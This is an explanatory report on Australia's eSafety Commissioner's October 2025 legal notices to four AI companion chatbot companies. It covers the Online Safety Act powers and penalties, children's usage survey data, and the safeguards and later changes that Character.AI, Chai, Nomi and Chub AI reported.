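# Australia's October 2025 legal notices to four AI companion chatbot companies

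## What the notices demanded and what legal force they had

On 16 October 2025 Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner (eSafety), gave legal notices to four companies that run AI companions, which are chatbots marketed for friendship, emotional support or romance. The companies were Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Glimpse.AI (Nomi), Chai Research (Chai) and Chub AI, whose service has the same name. Each had to explain how it had protected children between 1 July and 30 September 2025 from pornography, material that encourages self-harm or suicide, and child sexual exploitation and abuse material or activity (CSEA), which under Australian law includes AI-generated material. eSafety made the notices public on 23 October and published a summary of the answers on 24 March 2026.

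When eSafety announced the notices, the Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said that many of these chatbots could hold sexually explicit conversations with minors, and that there were concerns about them encouraging suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. She wanted the companies to show that they designed their services to prevent harm, not just respond to it. She also cited a report that Character.AI had nearly 160,000 monthly active users in Australia in June 2025. Until then, chatbots had been subject to few obligations under Australia's online safety rules. eSafety had recently registered industry codes that would change this, but those most relevant to chatbots did not take effect until March 2026.

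### How many children use AI companions

eSafety measured children's use a few months after it sent the notices. Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to machines*, surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 between 2 February and 4 March 2026. Of these, 1,539 (79%) had at some point used an AI assistant or an AI companion. Nearly all of that is assistants: 78% had used one, and 70% had used ChatGPT. Only 8% had ever used a companion, and 4% had done so in the previous four weeks. Still, Australia has about 2.5 million children of this age, so 8% comes to around 200,000 of them.

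Character.AI was the most popular companion, at 5%. Herbert and colleagues' full report of August 2026 put Chai at 2%, while eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, the March summary of the companies' answers, put it at 1% using the same survey. The difference may come from rounding a share near 1.5% after a small adjustment, but this is a guess. The March summary also put Chub AI at 0.4% and Nomi at 0.3%. In a sample of 1,950, those shares are about eight and six children, too few to show much beyond the fact that some children use the services.

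The survey has other weaknesses. It recruited children through their parents from an online panel, not by random sampling. Weighting can correct for age or region but not for the kind of family that joins a panel. Herbert and colleagues also warn that children may underreport companion use, for instance to hide it from a parent. Hiding it seems feasible, since only 43% of parents whose child had used a companion knew about it. Use was also higher in some groups relevant to a regulator's concerns about self-harm. Of children with a diagnosed mental health condition, 17% had used a companion, compared with 7% of children without a disability.

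### Who received a notice and who did not

Based on use alone, OpenAI was the obvious company to ask. Of the children who had used ChatGPT, 49% had used it for something personal, such as getting health advice or talking through their feelings, so a good deal of companion-like use happens on a service that eSafety left out.

eSafety's *Key Issues Brief* (2026), which officials prepared for parliamentary hearings in May 2026, has an answer ready for the question of why ChatGPT and Grok got no notice. eSafety considers Australian usage, what a company has already published about safety, and the chance to improve a company's understanding of Australian rules. It generally stops at four recipients, because a larger number delays review and publication. That explains the number better than the choice. Anima AI, another companion app, had about as many child users in the survey as Chai and was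 not among the four. (eSafety chose before it had the survey results.) As for Grok, eSafety had earlier sent the social media company X a notice that asked about Grok's safeguards against pro-terror material. X challenged it in the Administrative Review Tribunal, which sent the decision back to eSafety.

Chub AI was the only one of the four that had already left Australia. It withdrew its service on 1 October 2025, while eSafety was engaging with it about the Expectations and two weeks before the formal notice. eSafety still issued the notice because it was not certain that Chub AI would stay out of the country.

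Larger AI companies do not appear to have received a similar notice since, at least up to early December 2026. This is not certain, because eSafety can name the recipients of a notice but does not have to. The next one-off notices, in April 2026, went to Roblox, Minecraft, Fortnite and Steam, and concerned grooming, radicalisation and bullying in games. Google, Meta and Microsoft answer six-monthly notices, but these cover CSEA and sexual extortion across their services, not companion chat. In January 2026, eSafety also opened an investigation into xAI, the developer of Grok, but it used an enforceable industry standard rather than its power to issue notices (eSafety, 2026).

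### From the Act to the notice

The legal basis for the notices is the Online Safety Act 2021. Section 45 allows the Communications Minister to set Basic Online Safety Expectations (the Expectations), which describe the reasonable steps that online services should take to keep users safe. The Minister first set them in January 2022 and amended them in May 2024. They cover social media, messaging and a broad class of other online services that includes some providers of generative AI. Among other things, a provider should take reasonable steps to make its generative AI features safe, to keep pornography and similar material away from children, and to treat the best interests of the child as a primary consideration wherever children are likely to use the service. Neither the Act nor the Expectations defines "reasonable steps". eSafety gives examples but leaves each company to justify the steps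 it takes.

A company that ignores these expectations breaks no enforceable duty. Section 45(4) of the Act (Australian Government, 2021) provides that the Minister's determination "does not impose a duty that is enforceable by proceedings in a court". eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations Regulatory Guidance* (2025) describes compliance as "not mandatory". If eSafety concludes that a company has fallen short, it can publish a statement saying so, which may damage the company's reputation.

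Under section 56(2), however, the Commissioner can require a provider to write a one-off report on how far it met some or all of the Expectations during a set period. eSafety calls this demand a non-periodic notice, and the four companies received this kind. Before giving one, the Commissioner must consider, among other things, recent complaints about the service and any deficiencies in its safety practices or terms of use. The company then has at least 28 days to reply and can ask for a review of the decision to give the notice.

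Section 57 requires the company to comply as far as it can. The company must fill in eSafety's template and answer every question truthfully. It cannot refuse on the grounds that the information is commercially confidential or that the report might incriminate it.

Under these rules, even a company that truthfully reported having no safeguards would have fully complied with the notice. Nomi and Chub AI, for example, met the notice's requirements on staffing by reporting that they had no dedicated trust and safety staff.

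eSafety asked each company how it checked users' ages and what it did when it found someone below its minimum age. It also asked how the company enforced its terms of service, how many user reports it had confirmed as breaches, and how many people worked on safety as of 30 September. A longer set of questions covered the AI models. Each company had to list the name and version of every model it had in production and state whether the model was its own or came from elsewhere. It had to describe any tools that screened training data, user prompts and model outputs, and give each tool's error rate. eSafety also asked about red-teaming, which means probing a system for ways to make it behave unsafely, and about sentiment analysis, which assesses whether the text of a conversation has turned negative.

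### Two penalties

Accounts of the notices often run together two maximum penalties that differ by a factor of sixty.

The smaller penalty, up to A$825,000 a day, is for failing to answer. Section 57 sets it at 500 penalty units, which a court can multiply by five for a company. A penalty unit is a dollar amount that the government raises from time to time. At A$330 a unit, 2,500 units make A$825,000. (A footnote in the guidance uses A$313, probably an older value, which would give A$782,500.) The maximum applies per day in eSafety's announcement and per contravention in its 2026 brief. These are consistent if each day of delay counts as a new contravention.

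The larger figure, up to A$49.5 million, comes from a different part of the Act, which covers the enforceable codes and standards on illegal and age-restricted material. A company cannot incur that penalty merely by failing to answer a notice. Gordon and Levitan (2025), in *eSafety Commissioner issues notices to 4 AI companies*, a briefing from the law firm MinterEllison, wrongly stated that failure to respond could bring penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The mistake is easy to make because both figures appear a few lines apart in eSafety's announcement.

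eSafety can use a company's reply to a notice when it assesses whether that company complies with a code or standard. A reply that carries no penalty under the notice could therefore help eSafety start a case under the codes.

eSafety has been slow to collect penalties for unanswered notices, and has collected far less than the maximum. By April 2026, according to eSafety's brief, it had acted over four notices to three companies. Google received a formal warning. Telegram answered 160 days late and received an infringement notice for A$957,780, little more than the maximum penalty for one day, but did not pay it. X received an infringement notice for A$610,500 over a notice from February 2023, challenged it in court, and lost both the case and the appeal. eSafety's own penalty case against X, filed in December 2023, was still running.

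### How to read the March 2026 summary

After submitting its answers, a company can mark anything it thinks eSafety should not publish and give its reasons. eSafety considers these claims and writes a summary. The March 2026 document is therefore eSafety's summary of what the companies wrote about themselves. eSafety withheld some details, for instance where publishing them might endanger public safety.

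eSafety ran no technical tests and did no independent research to check the answers. The companies had a legal duty to be truthful, which counts for something, but a truthful company can still be wrong about how well its filters work. eSafety did ask for error rates, and none of the four supplied a full set of numbers, so the summary records where a company used a tool and offers no view on whether the tool was any good. Inman Grant has since made the general point herself. In a statement marking ten years in the job, which Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms* covered in November 2026, she argued that company policies and assurances cannot establish whether safeguards are effective, and that regulators need the means to examine systems independently.

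Most of the data is also global. The summary's figures for user reports about self-harm cover users worldwide, so readers cannot work out from them what Australian children encountered. The summary does not rank these four services against the rest of the market either. eSafety wrote that its choice of recipients did not in itself reflect its level of concern, and that other services might comply better or worse.

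The percentages need the most care. Many of them are shares of the AI models that a company used, and eSafety did not publish the number of models behind them. Nomi's figures make it possible to guess. They are 17%, 33%, 50%, 67% and 83%, which are one, two, three, four and five sixths. The smallest total that fits is six models. Twelve or eighteen would fit too, but six seems likelier for a company with seven staff. If that inference is right, each model is worth about 17 percentage points, and the finding that Nomi did not check prompts for new CSEA on 33% of its models means two models. (Chai's and Chub AI's percentages fit a total of nine in the same way.)

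The share of models checked also doesn't measure the share of conversations checked, because each model counts the same whether it handles nearly all of a service's chat or makes an occasional picture. If a company left 17% of its models unchecked, almost all of its conversations could be unchecked, or almost none.

The summary also contradicts itself on Nomi's safety checks. According to the text, Nomi lacks tools to detect self-harm material in the outputs of 17% of its models, but the chart description says it uses such tools on 17% and lacks them on 83%. Nomi has six models, so either one or five lack these tools. The pornography figures conflict in the same way, with 33% of models unchecked according to the text and 67% according to the chart.

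## What Character.AI and Chai reported and changed

A company that runs an AI companion can check users' ages at signup, screen each message before it reaches an AI model, train the model to behave safely, screen its replies, and employ people to review user reports. Character.AI reported taking some action at each of these stages. Chai's measures had more gaps. Neither company could reliably tell how old its users were, which weakened all the later checks.

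### Character.AI's two versions

Character.AI's minimum age is 13, and in 2025 it ran one version of its service for teenagers and another for adults. Which version a user got depended mainly on the age they gave at signup, so a 15-year-old who claimed to be 18 got the adult version. App store ratings did little to prevent this because, as eSafety points out, Apple's age checks applied only where parental controls were on. When Character.AI found a user under 13, it permanently banned or suspended the account.

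According to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024), Character.AI had developed a separate model for teenagers by December 2024, two months after a mother sued the company over her son's death and ten months before eSafety's notice. The teenage version had a model with extra guardrails, fewer characters, and classifiers (models that sort text or images into categories) set to block more content on harmful topics. It notified users after an hour on the service, and parents could see reports on their child's activity. Both versions filtered sexual content, but the adult version's filters were looser.

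In both versions, classifiers screened users' messages for CSEA, self-harm and sexual content, and the adult version also had lists of banned keywords. Character.AI checked uploaded images with PhotoDNA, which looks for matches in a database of confirmed abuse images. Because this kind of matching finds only material that has already been catalogued ("known" CSEA), it cannot find "new" CSEA, such as a scene a user has just written.

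Character.AI directed users to support if their messages matched a list of terms about suicide or self-harm. In the teenage version, a classifier that checked the model's replies could also trigger a referral. The classifier probably mattered, because a list misses people who describe their distress in other words. Teenagers using the adult version did not have this additional check.

Character.AI had an estimated 27 models, based on percentages eSafety published, although one figure is a percentage point off what that total would give. On that count, nine were the company's own and eighteen came from outside suppliers or open-source communities. Character.AI screened the training data for nearly all its own models. It may not have known what the others were originally trained on, but it screened the data it used to train models further, including past user conversations. It also ran classifiers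 on the replies of every model that produced text, images or video, and reported regular red-teaming of all its models.

When eSafety asked for the filters' error rates, Character.AI replied that its monitoring did not translate into such a metric and that it measured precision and recall, among other things. The objection is fair, because eSafety defines the error rate as the share of all predictions that are wrong. If one message in a thousand is harmful, a filter that never flags anything has an error rate of only 0.1%. Precision (the share of flagged messages that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful messages that the filter flags) are much more informative. Since Character.AI says it measures both, it should have figures for them, but eSafety published none.

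The clearest gap was that Character.AI banned or suspended users when new CSEA appeared in a model's reply, but not when its filters detected new CSEA in the user's own message. Users could therefore keep trying after the filter blocked their requests, without losing their accounts. Teenagers who made such requests saw a pop-up admonishing them.

When users' messages contained new CSEA, Character.AI also did not report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports, although it did report known CSEA. eSafety notes that US companies have a legal duty to report child sexual abuse material to NCMEC when they find it, but does not say that Character.AI breached that duty.

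Character.AI had 37 people working on trust and safety: 11 contracted moderators, 5 moderators on staff, 5 engineers who spent at least half their time on it, and 16 others. Over the three months, the company confirmed 3,164 user reports about pornography, 1,527 about CSEA and 642 about self-harm. That is about 58 a day, or between three and four for each moderator, not counting reports that moderators read and rejected or any review of what the classifiers flagged. eSafety considered the team small for the number of users.

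### Why Character.AI ended chat for teenagers

On 29 October 2025, thirteen days after eSafety gave its notice, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* that the company was also launching a system to check users' ages.

The ban came soon after the notice, which may have added to the pressure on Character.AI but is unlikely to have been the main cause. The ban applied worldwide, and Australia had only about 160,000 of the company's monthly users. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) linked the decision to pressure from lawmakers and many lawsuits. In a statement that Movieguide quoted, the company mentioned news reports and "questions from regulators" about what teenagers might encounter. eSafety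 may well have been one of those regulators, but Character.AI announced the ban before it had to answer the notice, which the law gave it until at least 13 November to do.

The notice is more likely to have prompted the age checks in Australia. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported in late November that Character.AI's new system ran only in the United States, with no date for other countries. The system inferred a user's age from signals such as login information and activity on the platform. Users it wrongly classified as minors could submit a selfie through an outside firm, Persona, and then an identity document if the selfie failed. Without this system, the ban in Australia presumably relied at first on the ages users had declared, so a 15-year-old who claimed to be an adult could keep chatting.

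Character.AI told eSafety that it introduced age assurance (any method of verifying, estimating or inferring age) for Australian users in early 2026. eSafety's March summary also dates the end of under-18 chat in Australia to early 2026, but the *Character.AI* page in its guide to popular apps gives 25 November 2025. The ban may have taken effect late in Australia, or eSafety may have dated it from when age checks began helping to enforce it.

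Either way, the Australian checks followed the notice, but they also arrived around the time enforceable codes on age-restricted material took effect, on 9 March 2026. Those codes were enough to prompt at least one company that was not among the four to plan age checks. According to JanitorAI's *Age Verification for Australia, Brazil, and the UK*, the chatbot site planned to start checking Australian users' ages on 24 April 2026 because the codes required it.

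The notice may have had more influence on a smaller change. Character.AI told eSafety that it did not use sentiment analysis but was "working to develop" such a mechanism so that it could intervene in a crisis. Giella reported in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that in 2026 the company also outlined measures to help users who express suicidal thoughts find support. It is unclear whether these measures include the sentiment tool, and lawsuits over suicide gave the company a reason to build one regardless of the notice.

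### Character.AI's bankruptcy and the sale of users' chats

A year after the notice, Character.AI was up for sale. It filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a US process that lets a company keep operating under court supervision, on 12 October 2026, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would wind the platform down if it found no suitable buyer. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Earlier in 2026, it had settled several lawsuits that accused it of pushing teenagers to self-harm and suicide.

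Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company incorporated one day before Character.AI selected it on 14 November, made the opening bid for the app. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the company offered $10 million in cash. The assets included private conversations from more than 21 million US accounts, about 2.1 million of them registered to minors, along with location-related data and internal risk scores for users Character.AI had flagged.

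The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, arguing that Character.AI had promised not to sell users' data and that the proposed terms put no meaningful limits on what a buyer could do with it. Character.AI had also tried to keep the bidder's financial backer secret. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge made disclosure a condition of approving the opening bid. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

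Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December. Character.AI put the winning bid at over $32 million in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), and The News International reported that $24.7 million of it was cash. Disney separately won a $20 million licence to some of the company's technology, but the licence excludes the app and users' chat histories. Smirks and Pangs will receive adult users' accounts and chats with the platform, but Character.AI said it would not transfer any under-18 accounts or associated data.

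This gives the attorneys general part of what they wanted, but it works only if Character.AI knows who is under 18. If a child gave a false age at signup and no later check caught it, the new owner will get that child's chats as an adult's. The new owner may also get chats that someone wrote at 15 if that person has since turned 18, although the attorneys general specifically objected to selling chats that users created as minors. Character.AI did not say in its announcement whether it would delete the minors' data it keeps. The published account figures cover only the United States, so the number of Australian children affected is unknown.

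As of 5 December 2026, the court had not approved the sale. It had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expected to complete the sale around the end of the month.

### Where Chai's checks ran out

Chai's minimum age is 18. According to *Chai AI*, another page in eSafety's guide to apps, the service is "uncensored" and may show sexual or violent content unprompted. Chai took no action when it found users below its minimum age, whereas the other three companies closed such accounts. Users could switch "not safe for work" content on or off. Chai did remove characters from its public feed and default search results if its classifiers flagged them as unsuitable for children.

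Chai probably had nine models, and eSafety considered six of them relevant to screening users' messages. Chai screened messages to three of the six, relied on an outside partner for one and left two unscreened. Those two are the 22% of models listed without prompt checks in eSafety's summary, and they make up a third of the relevant models.

This gap may be less serious than it sounds. eSafety counted audio models as relevant when it looked at users' messages but not when it looked at replies. It counted six relevant models for messages and three for replies, which suggests that three of the six were audio models. eSafety did not say which two models were unscreened, but if they only turned text into speech, the text may already have passed through a filter elsewhere.

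The Chai model that ran on the partner's systems is more worrying, because the partner checked what users typed but not what the model wrote. It was one of only three models that eSafety considered relevant to screening replies. Chai argued that checking inputs resulted in harmful outputs "being blocked at the infrastructure level", but this works only when a harmful reply follows from a harmful message. On a service where sexual content may appear unprompted, a filter that checks only users' messages will miss some of it.

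For the models it hosted itself, Chai used a reward model, which scores replies so that a system can favour better ones. It also used a "Family Friendly Score" to penalise toxic replies during training. Like Character.AI, it trained models on users' past conversations, after filtering them, and reported red-teaming all its models. It described its tools' error rates only as high, medium or low.

Chai counted 6.5 trust and safety staff, including moderators and engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on the work. It confirmed 504 user reports about pornography, 28 about self-harm and 8 about CSEA. Character.AI had 1,527 CSEA reports, but it is a larger company, and the numbers depend on how willing users are to report and how easy it is, so the difference is not good evidence that Chai was safer. After the notice, Chai told eSafety that it had upgraded its reporting system or intended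 to, so the old one may have missed a lot. Chai did not say that it reported CSEA to NCMEC or the police.

### Did Chai direct users to help?

eSafety's account of how Chai handled self-harm appears to contradict itself. One of its main findings is that Chai did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages, and eSafety repeated this in its media release. But the summary also includes Chai's description of a substitute model that took over when a classifier flagged a message. For self-harm, according to Chai, this model provided "resources and de-escalation".

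Both statements could be true if the substitute model began offering resources only after September 2025. Chai told eSafety that it was "rolling out" a system to refuse and redirect messages about self-harm and CSEA, and eSafety lists real-time redirection among the changes that companies had made or intended to make since the notice.

However, eSafety also describes the substitute model in its account of the reporting period, when the model was used to tell users that their message was inappropriate. Perhaps eSafety did not count a chatbot's reply as directing someone to help. Telling a person in crisis that their message is inappropriate is very different from giving them the number of a crisis line. An example of the substitute model's reply would probably settle the question, but eSafety did not publish one.

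### The dispute over sentiment analysis

None of the four companies used sentiment analysis, but Chai was the only one to reject it on principle. It told eSafety that it "purposefully" avoided the technique, which it considered "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling".

Chai's objection to sentiment analysis is reasonable if the term means what eSafety says it does, assessing whether text is positive, negative or neutral. A ghost story can be negative throughout without anything being wrong with its author, and someone planning suicide may write quite calmly. Chai instead used what it called intent classification, which tries to identify the goal of a conversation.

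eSafety had something broader in mind, though. It accepts that some forms of sentiment analysis struggle with intent and coded language. But it argues that suitably trained language models can interpret context and detect when a conversation begins to shift towards self-harm. A tool that did this would be doing much more than scoring tone, and it sounds a lot like intent classification. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about the name.

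Chai described classifiers that flag messages, while eSafety wants companies to notice gradual change across a conversation. A conversation can become dangerous over several weeks without any single message looking alarming. But a story can also turn dark gradually, so a tool that follows the whole conversation still has to distinguish the writer from the character. Neither Chai nor eSafety offered evidence of how well its preferred method does this.

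Both methods also depend on what users write. In eSafety's survey, 47% of the children who had used an AI assistant or companion said one had made them feel something negative. Only 10% of those children told the assistant or companion how they felt every time or most of the time.

### Chai's paywall

Chai does not appear to have responded publicly to eSafety's findings, so eSafety is the source for its later changes. The main change was the end of free access in Australia, which Chai told eSafety it no longer offered as of 8 March 2026. People there could still download the app but needed a paid subscription to chat. The codes took effect the next day, which suggests that they influenced this change more than the notice five months earlier did.

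A subscription will keep some children out, because many would have to ask a parent to pay, but it doesn't verify the user's age. A 15-year-old may have a debit card or use an app store account linked to a parent's card, and eSafety mentions no age check that Chai added alongside the subscription. eSafety's undated guide page says Chai offers a free trial. If that applies in Australia, a child might be able to start chatting without paying.

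## What Nomi and Chub AI reported and changed

Neither Nomi nor Chub AI had dedicated safety staff, although Nomi told eSafety that its seven employees spent some of their time on safety. Both companies red-teamed some but not all of their models. Chub AI had no error rates for any of its filtering tools. Nomi had error rates for some of its tools from over a year earlier, but no longer recorded them.

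eSafety accepts that a small company may lack the staff or money to red-team every model. But size doesn't explain all the gaps, because a company can get some safety tools ready-made. Chub AI used a detector from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, to look for known CSEA in images that users uploaded to some of its models. Nomi also let users upload images but did not check them for known CSEA. It explained that it did not train its models on images, and that users could never replicate the likeness of an uploaded image. This may stop someone from turning a photo of a real child into a new abuse image. It does nothing about a user who uploads an existing abuse image, which is what such a detector is for.

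### Nomi's unfiltered main model

Nomi's minimum age is 18. According to eSafety's app guide page *Nomi.AI*, users give their own age when they sign up, choose whether their companion is a friend, romantic partner or mentor, and can have conversations with sexual and violent themes.

Of Nomi's estimated six models, four were commercial models used without modification, one was a model that volunteers had adapted and shared, and one was its own. Nomi did not do the initial training for its own model, so it presumably adapted someone else's. It trained the model with users' past conversations and human ratings of the model's replies, and used a classifier to detect CSEA and self-harm material during the rating stage.

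Nomi screened users' messages with classifiers and lists of banned keywords, but only for some models. It did not check for new CSEA on 33% of its models (probably two), or for self-harm and pornography on 50% (probably three). The models with no checks for self-harm or pornography included Nomi's own, which eSafety elsewhere calls the company's "main" proprietary model. The keyword lists Nomi described were on image and video models. The main model probably wrote most of the text chat. If so, most conversations on Nomi had no filter to detect a user writing about suicide.

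When Nomi detected a request for an image that might contain child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA), it told the user to stop and kept the details for future red-teaming. Repeated attempts led to a seven-day suspension, which eSafety did not consider appropriate for unlawful material. Nomi was much stricter about age, and permanently banned or suspended users it found to be under 18.

Nomi did not warn these users that they might be committing a crime. It also did not state that it reported CSEA to the police or NCMEC. eSafety says in its media release that Nomi did not report it. That is probably right, since Nomi had every reason to mention any reports when it responded to the notice, but the summary shows only that Nomi did not state that it had made any.

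Nomi took some steps to prevent abuse. It blocked certain keywords and descriptions to stop users from creating companions who appeared to be children, and it did not let users share companions with each other. It confirmed only two user reports about CSEA and two about self-harm in the three months. Its terms of service did not specifically prohibit generating CSEA or instructions for suicide, so some users may not have known they could report this content.

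### Can the companion notice distress by itself?

When eSafety asked about sentiment analysis, Nomi said it did not need a separate tool. It considered detecting a user's feelings to be a task its language model "intrinsically learned" in training, and said that properly trained models were better at recognising distress and responding with empathy.

The claim about recognition is plausible, and eSafety also believes that suitably trained language models can do this. The disagreement is more about whether the model that plays the companion can also be the only safeguard in the conversation. If it misses a sign of distress, or stays in character when it should not, nothing else on the service will catch the mistake.

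eSafety wanted companion chatbots to direct users in distress to support, as well as recognise the distress. It found that Nomi did not do this when it detected self-harm in users' messages. A companion could respond warmly to a suicidal user without ever mentioning a crisis line.

A proper test would start with conversations that clinicians had labelled for signs of distress, including some in which the person hints at it, jokes about it or speaks through a fictional character. Nomi could then measure how often its model detected the distress, how often it flagged distress that was not there, and how often it referred the person to help. Some conversations would need to be very long, because people talk to companions for months. The test should also cover the personalities that users create, since a flirty romantic partner may handle the same message differently from a mentor. Running a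 separate classifier on the same conversations would show whether Nomi was right that it did not need one.

eSafety published no results of this kind. Nomi did say that thousands of people had tested its own model for CSEA and self-harm before release, and that it held back models that failed its self-harm checks. This is useful, but a model that never encourages self-harm may still fail to notice that a user is at risk.

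### Two sets of figures for Nomi's replies

As mentioned earlier, eSafety's summary contradicts itself on how many of Nomi's models had output checks. The full figures are:

| Material | Models without output checks, according to the text | Models without output checks, according to the chart description |
|---|---|---|
| New CSEA | 50% | 50% |
| Self-harm | 17% | 83% |
| Pornography | 33% | 67% |

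The two figures in each row add up to 100%, so someone probably swapped the checked and unchecked models in one of the two places. The CSEA figures would match even after a swap, because half the models had checks and half did not.

Some weak evidence supports the chart. If the text is right, Nomi checked outputs for pornography and self-harm on more models than it did for CSEA. That would be a strange priority for a service that allows sexual conversations, and the opposite of how it screened users' messages. Also, the only output tool that eSafety specifically attributes to Nomi, a list of negative keywords, was for CSEA. But commercial models may come with their makers' filters for nudity or self-harm, and Nomi might have counted those. Only Nomi's original answers could settle this, and eSafety has not published them.

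The text also says Nomi's main model was one of those without output checks for pornography. This may matter more than the percentages, but if the text does have the two groups swapped, it could be wrong about the main model too.

### What Nomi promised

After the reporting period, Nomi added a hidden instruction to the "Boundaries" section of every companion's settings, telling the companion to reject CSEA and any encouragement of self-harm. This takes little effort and probably helps, particularly with a model that had no filter on self-harm messages. But it works only if the companion follows the instruction, and it includes no check on whether the companion has done so. eSafety also lists better detection of child sexual abuse material and self-harm among the changes Nomi had made or intended to make, but does not describe any new detection tool.

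Nomi also committed to "implementing further age assurance functionality", according to eSafety's media release of March 2026. It gave no date, and as of early December 2026 there is no public sign that it has introduced the new checks, though it may have done so without an announcement. eSafety's guide still describes users giving their own age, but the page is undated and may be old.

Nomi was not unusual in having no age checks ready by March, though its undated promise is harder to excuse nine months later. Biometric Update's *Australia expands age checks to AI chatbots, app stores, porn sites* describes a Reuters survey of 50 AI platforms from about a week before the new codes took effect. Nine had introduced or announced age assurance, and another 11 had blanket content filters or planned to block Australians altogether. The other 30 had apparently done none of these.

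### What Chub AI left unchecked

Chub AI used only community fine-tuned models, which members of open platforms such as Hugging Face adapt and share. It had further tuned 56% of them itself, probably five out of nine. It screened the data for this tuning for new CSEA on only one model, if eSafety's figure of 11% is a share of all nine. It did not screen any of the data for self-harm or pornography. Unlike the other three companies, Chub AI did not train models on users' conversations, and it said it had added no new data since 2023.

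Chub AI's only filter for new CSEA in users' messages was a list of banned words and phrases, which covered 56% of its models. Users could get past such a list with a misspelling or a euphemism, or by describing a child without using a listed word. The company did not check messages for self-harm or pornography, and it had no tools to check the output of any text, image or video model.

Chub AI told eSafety that it instead chose models it believed were less likely to generate adult content. This might reduce such content, but it is not a safeguard, because a model's behaviour depends heavily on what people ask it to do, and a companion service lets users give it a character and a scenario. Chub AI also altered more than half of its models, which may have changed the tendencies it chose them for. Even if only one reply in a thousand were sexual, a service that sent a million replies would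 send a thousand sexual ones. Without output checks, Chub AI had no routine way to find out how often its models produced sexual content. A model that seldom writes sexual content may also still encourage self-harm.

The rest of the service also makes this approach hard to take seriously. Chub AI let users turn on "not safe for work" content, and some of its companions were explicitly for adults, so a model that really avoided adult content would have suited those companions poorly.

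When Chub AI detected CSEA images in users' prompts, it removed them, reported them to an enforcement authority, told the user that the behaviour was criminal and deleted the account. As reported, this was a much stronger response than Nomi's. Chub AI also confirmed 47 reports of CSEA, all about drawings and all from trusted flaggers, people or organisations with recognised expertise in identifying harmful content. The lack of confirmed reports from ordinary users suggests that Chub AI could not rely on them to find what its filters missed.

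### Why Chub AI left before its notice arrived

Chub AI told eSafety that it had blocked all adult-oriented companions for Australian users from July 2025. But Australians who searched for some companions saw this message: "By law, some content is restricted in your country. Please use a VPN". A VPN, or virtual private network, sends a user's internet traffic through a server elsewhere, so websites detect the server's location instead of the user's. Chub AI was telling people how to get around its own block, and it had no reliable way of knowing which of them were children.

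On 1 October, two weeks before its formal notice, Chub AI blocked access to its whole service from Australia. eSafety's summary links this decision to its engagement with the company. Its media release wrongly lists the withdrawal among changes made after the companies received their notices.

The likely explanation is that Chub AI had already seen a draft notice. eSafety's *LOG 152 Document Set* (2026), released under freedom of information law, includes a briefing for a meeting with Character.AI, dated 17 September 2025. By then, Character.AI had received a draft notice and a list of likely questions for the final version. The briefing does not mention Chub AI, but eSafety probably sent drafts to all four companies at around the same time. eSafety's *Log 207 Document Set* (2026), released under the same law, supports this with a brief for parliamentary hearings, which says the notice process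 was "already on foot" when Chub AI withdrew.

Inman Grant may have described the same exchange at the SXSW Sydney festival. AMI's *‘It’s all about emotional manipulation … for monetisation’* (2025) quotes her as saying that one company responded to "the legal notice" by claiming to block all Australian users under 18. eSafety then tested this and found that the company had a guide for young people on using a VPN to get around the block. The article appears to date from 15 October, the day before the formal notices, so she probably meant a draft notice. She did not name the company. Chub AI is the obvious candidate because of its message about VPNs, but a one-line message is not quite a guide, and Chub AI had blocked all Australians, not just children.

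So eSafety's engagement probably contributed to the withdrawal, although the formal notice could not have. It is less clear that eSafety prompted the earlier block on adult companions, which began in July, before any publicly known contact with Chub AI.

### What the geo-block achieves

A geo-block usually works by looking up the country of a user's IP address, the number that identifies their internet connection. It will stop a child who finds Chub AI through a search or a friend's link and doesn't know how to get around the block or doesn't try to. This probably describes many children, and the block works without age checks. eSafety called the withdrawal a positive development.

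eSafety has accepted geo-blocking elsewhere too. When it ordered X and Meta to remove graphic footage under a different power, eSafety told them that blocking the material in Australia would be enough to comply. But a child who wants a companion has more reason to keep trying than someone who might otherwise have come across a video by accident, and Chub AI had already suggested a way in.

Chub AI could make this harder by also blocking connections from known VPN servers. According to a government brief in the Log 207 documents, Australia's trial of age assurance technology showed that tech companies can tell when a VPN is in use. It is not publicly known whether Chub AI blocks VPN connections.

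The geo-block also did not make the service itself safer. Chub AI told eSafety that it made no changes as a result of red-teaming during the reporting period, and the only improvement eSafety lists since then is the company's withdrawal from Australia. Children in other countries, and Australian children with a VPN, may therefore still be using models whose replies nobody checks.

eSafety's survey of children cannot show how many Australians still get through. It took place four months after the withdrawal, but the published figure for Chub AI, 0.4%, covers children who had ever used it, including those who stopped before October.

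## How the notices connect to the safety codes, the under-16 law and the duty of care

eSafety can use a transparency notice to make a company describe its safeguards, but not to make it add any. To require safeguards, eSafety relies on two sets of enforceable rules under the same Act. The Unlawful Material Codes and Standards cover illegal content, such as child sexual exploitation and abuse material and pro-terror material. The Age-Restricted Material Codes cover content that is mostly legal for adults but unsuitable for children, such as pornography and material that encourages self-harm.

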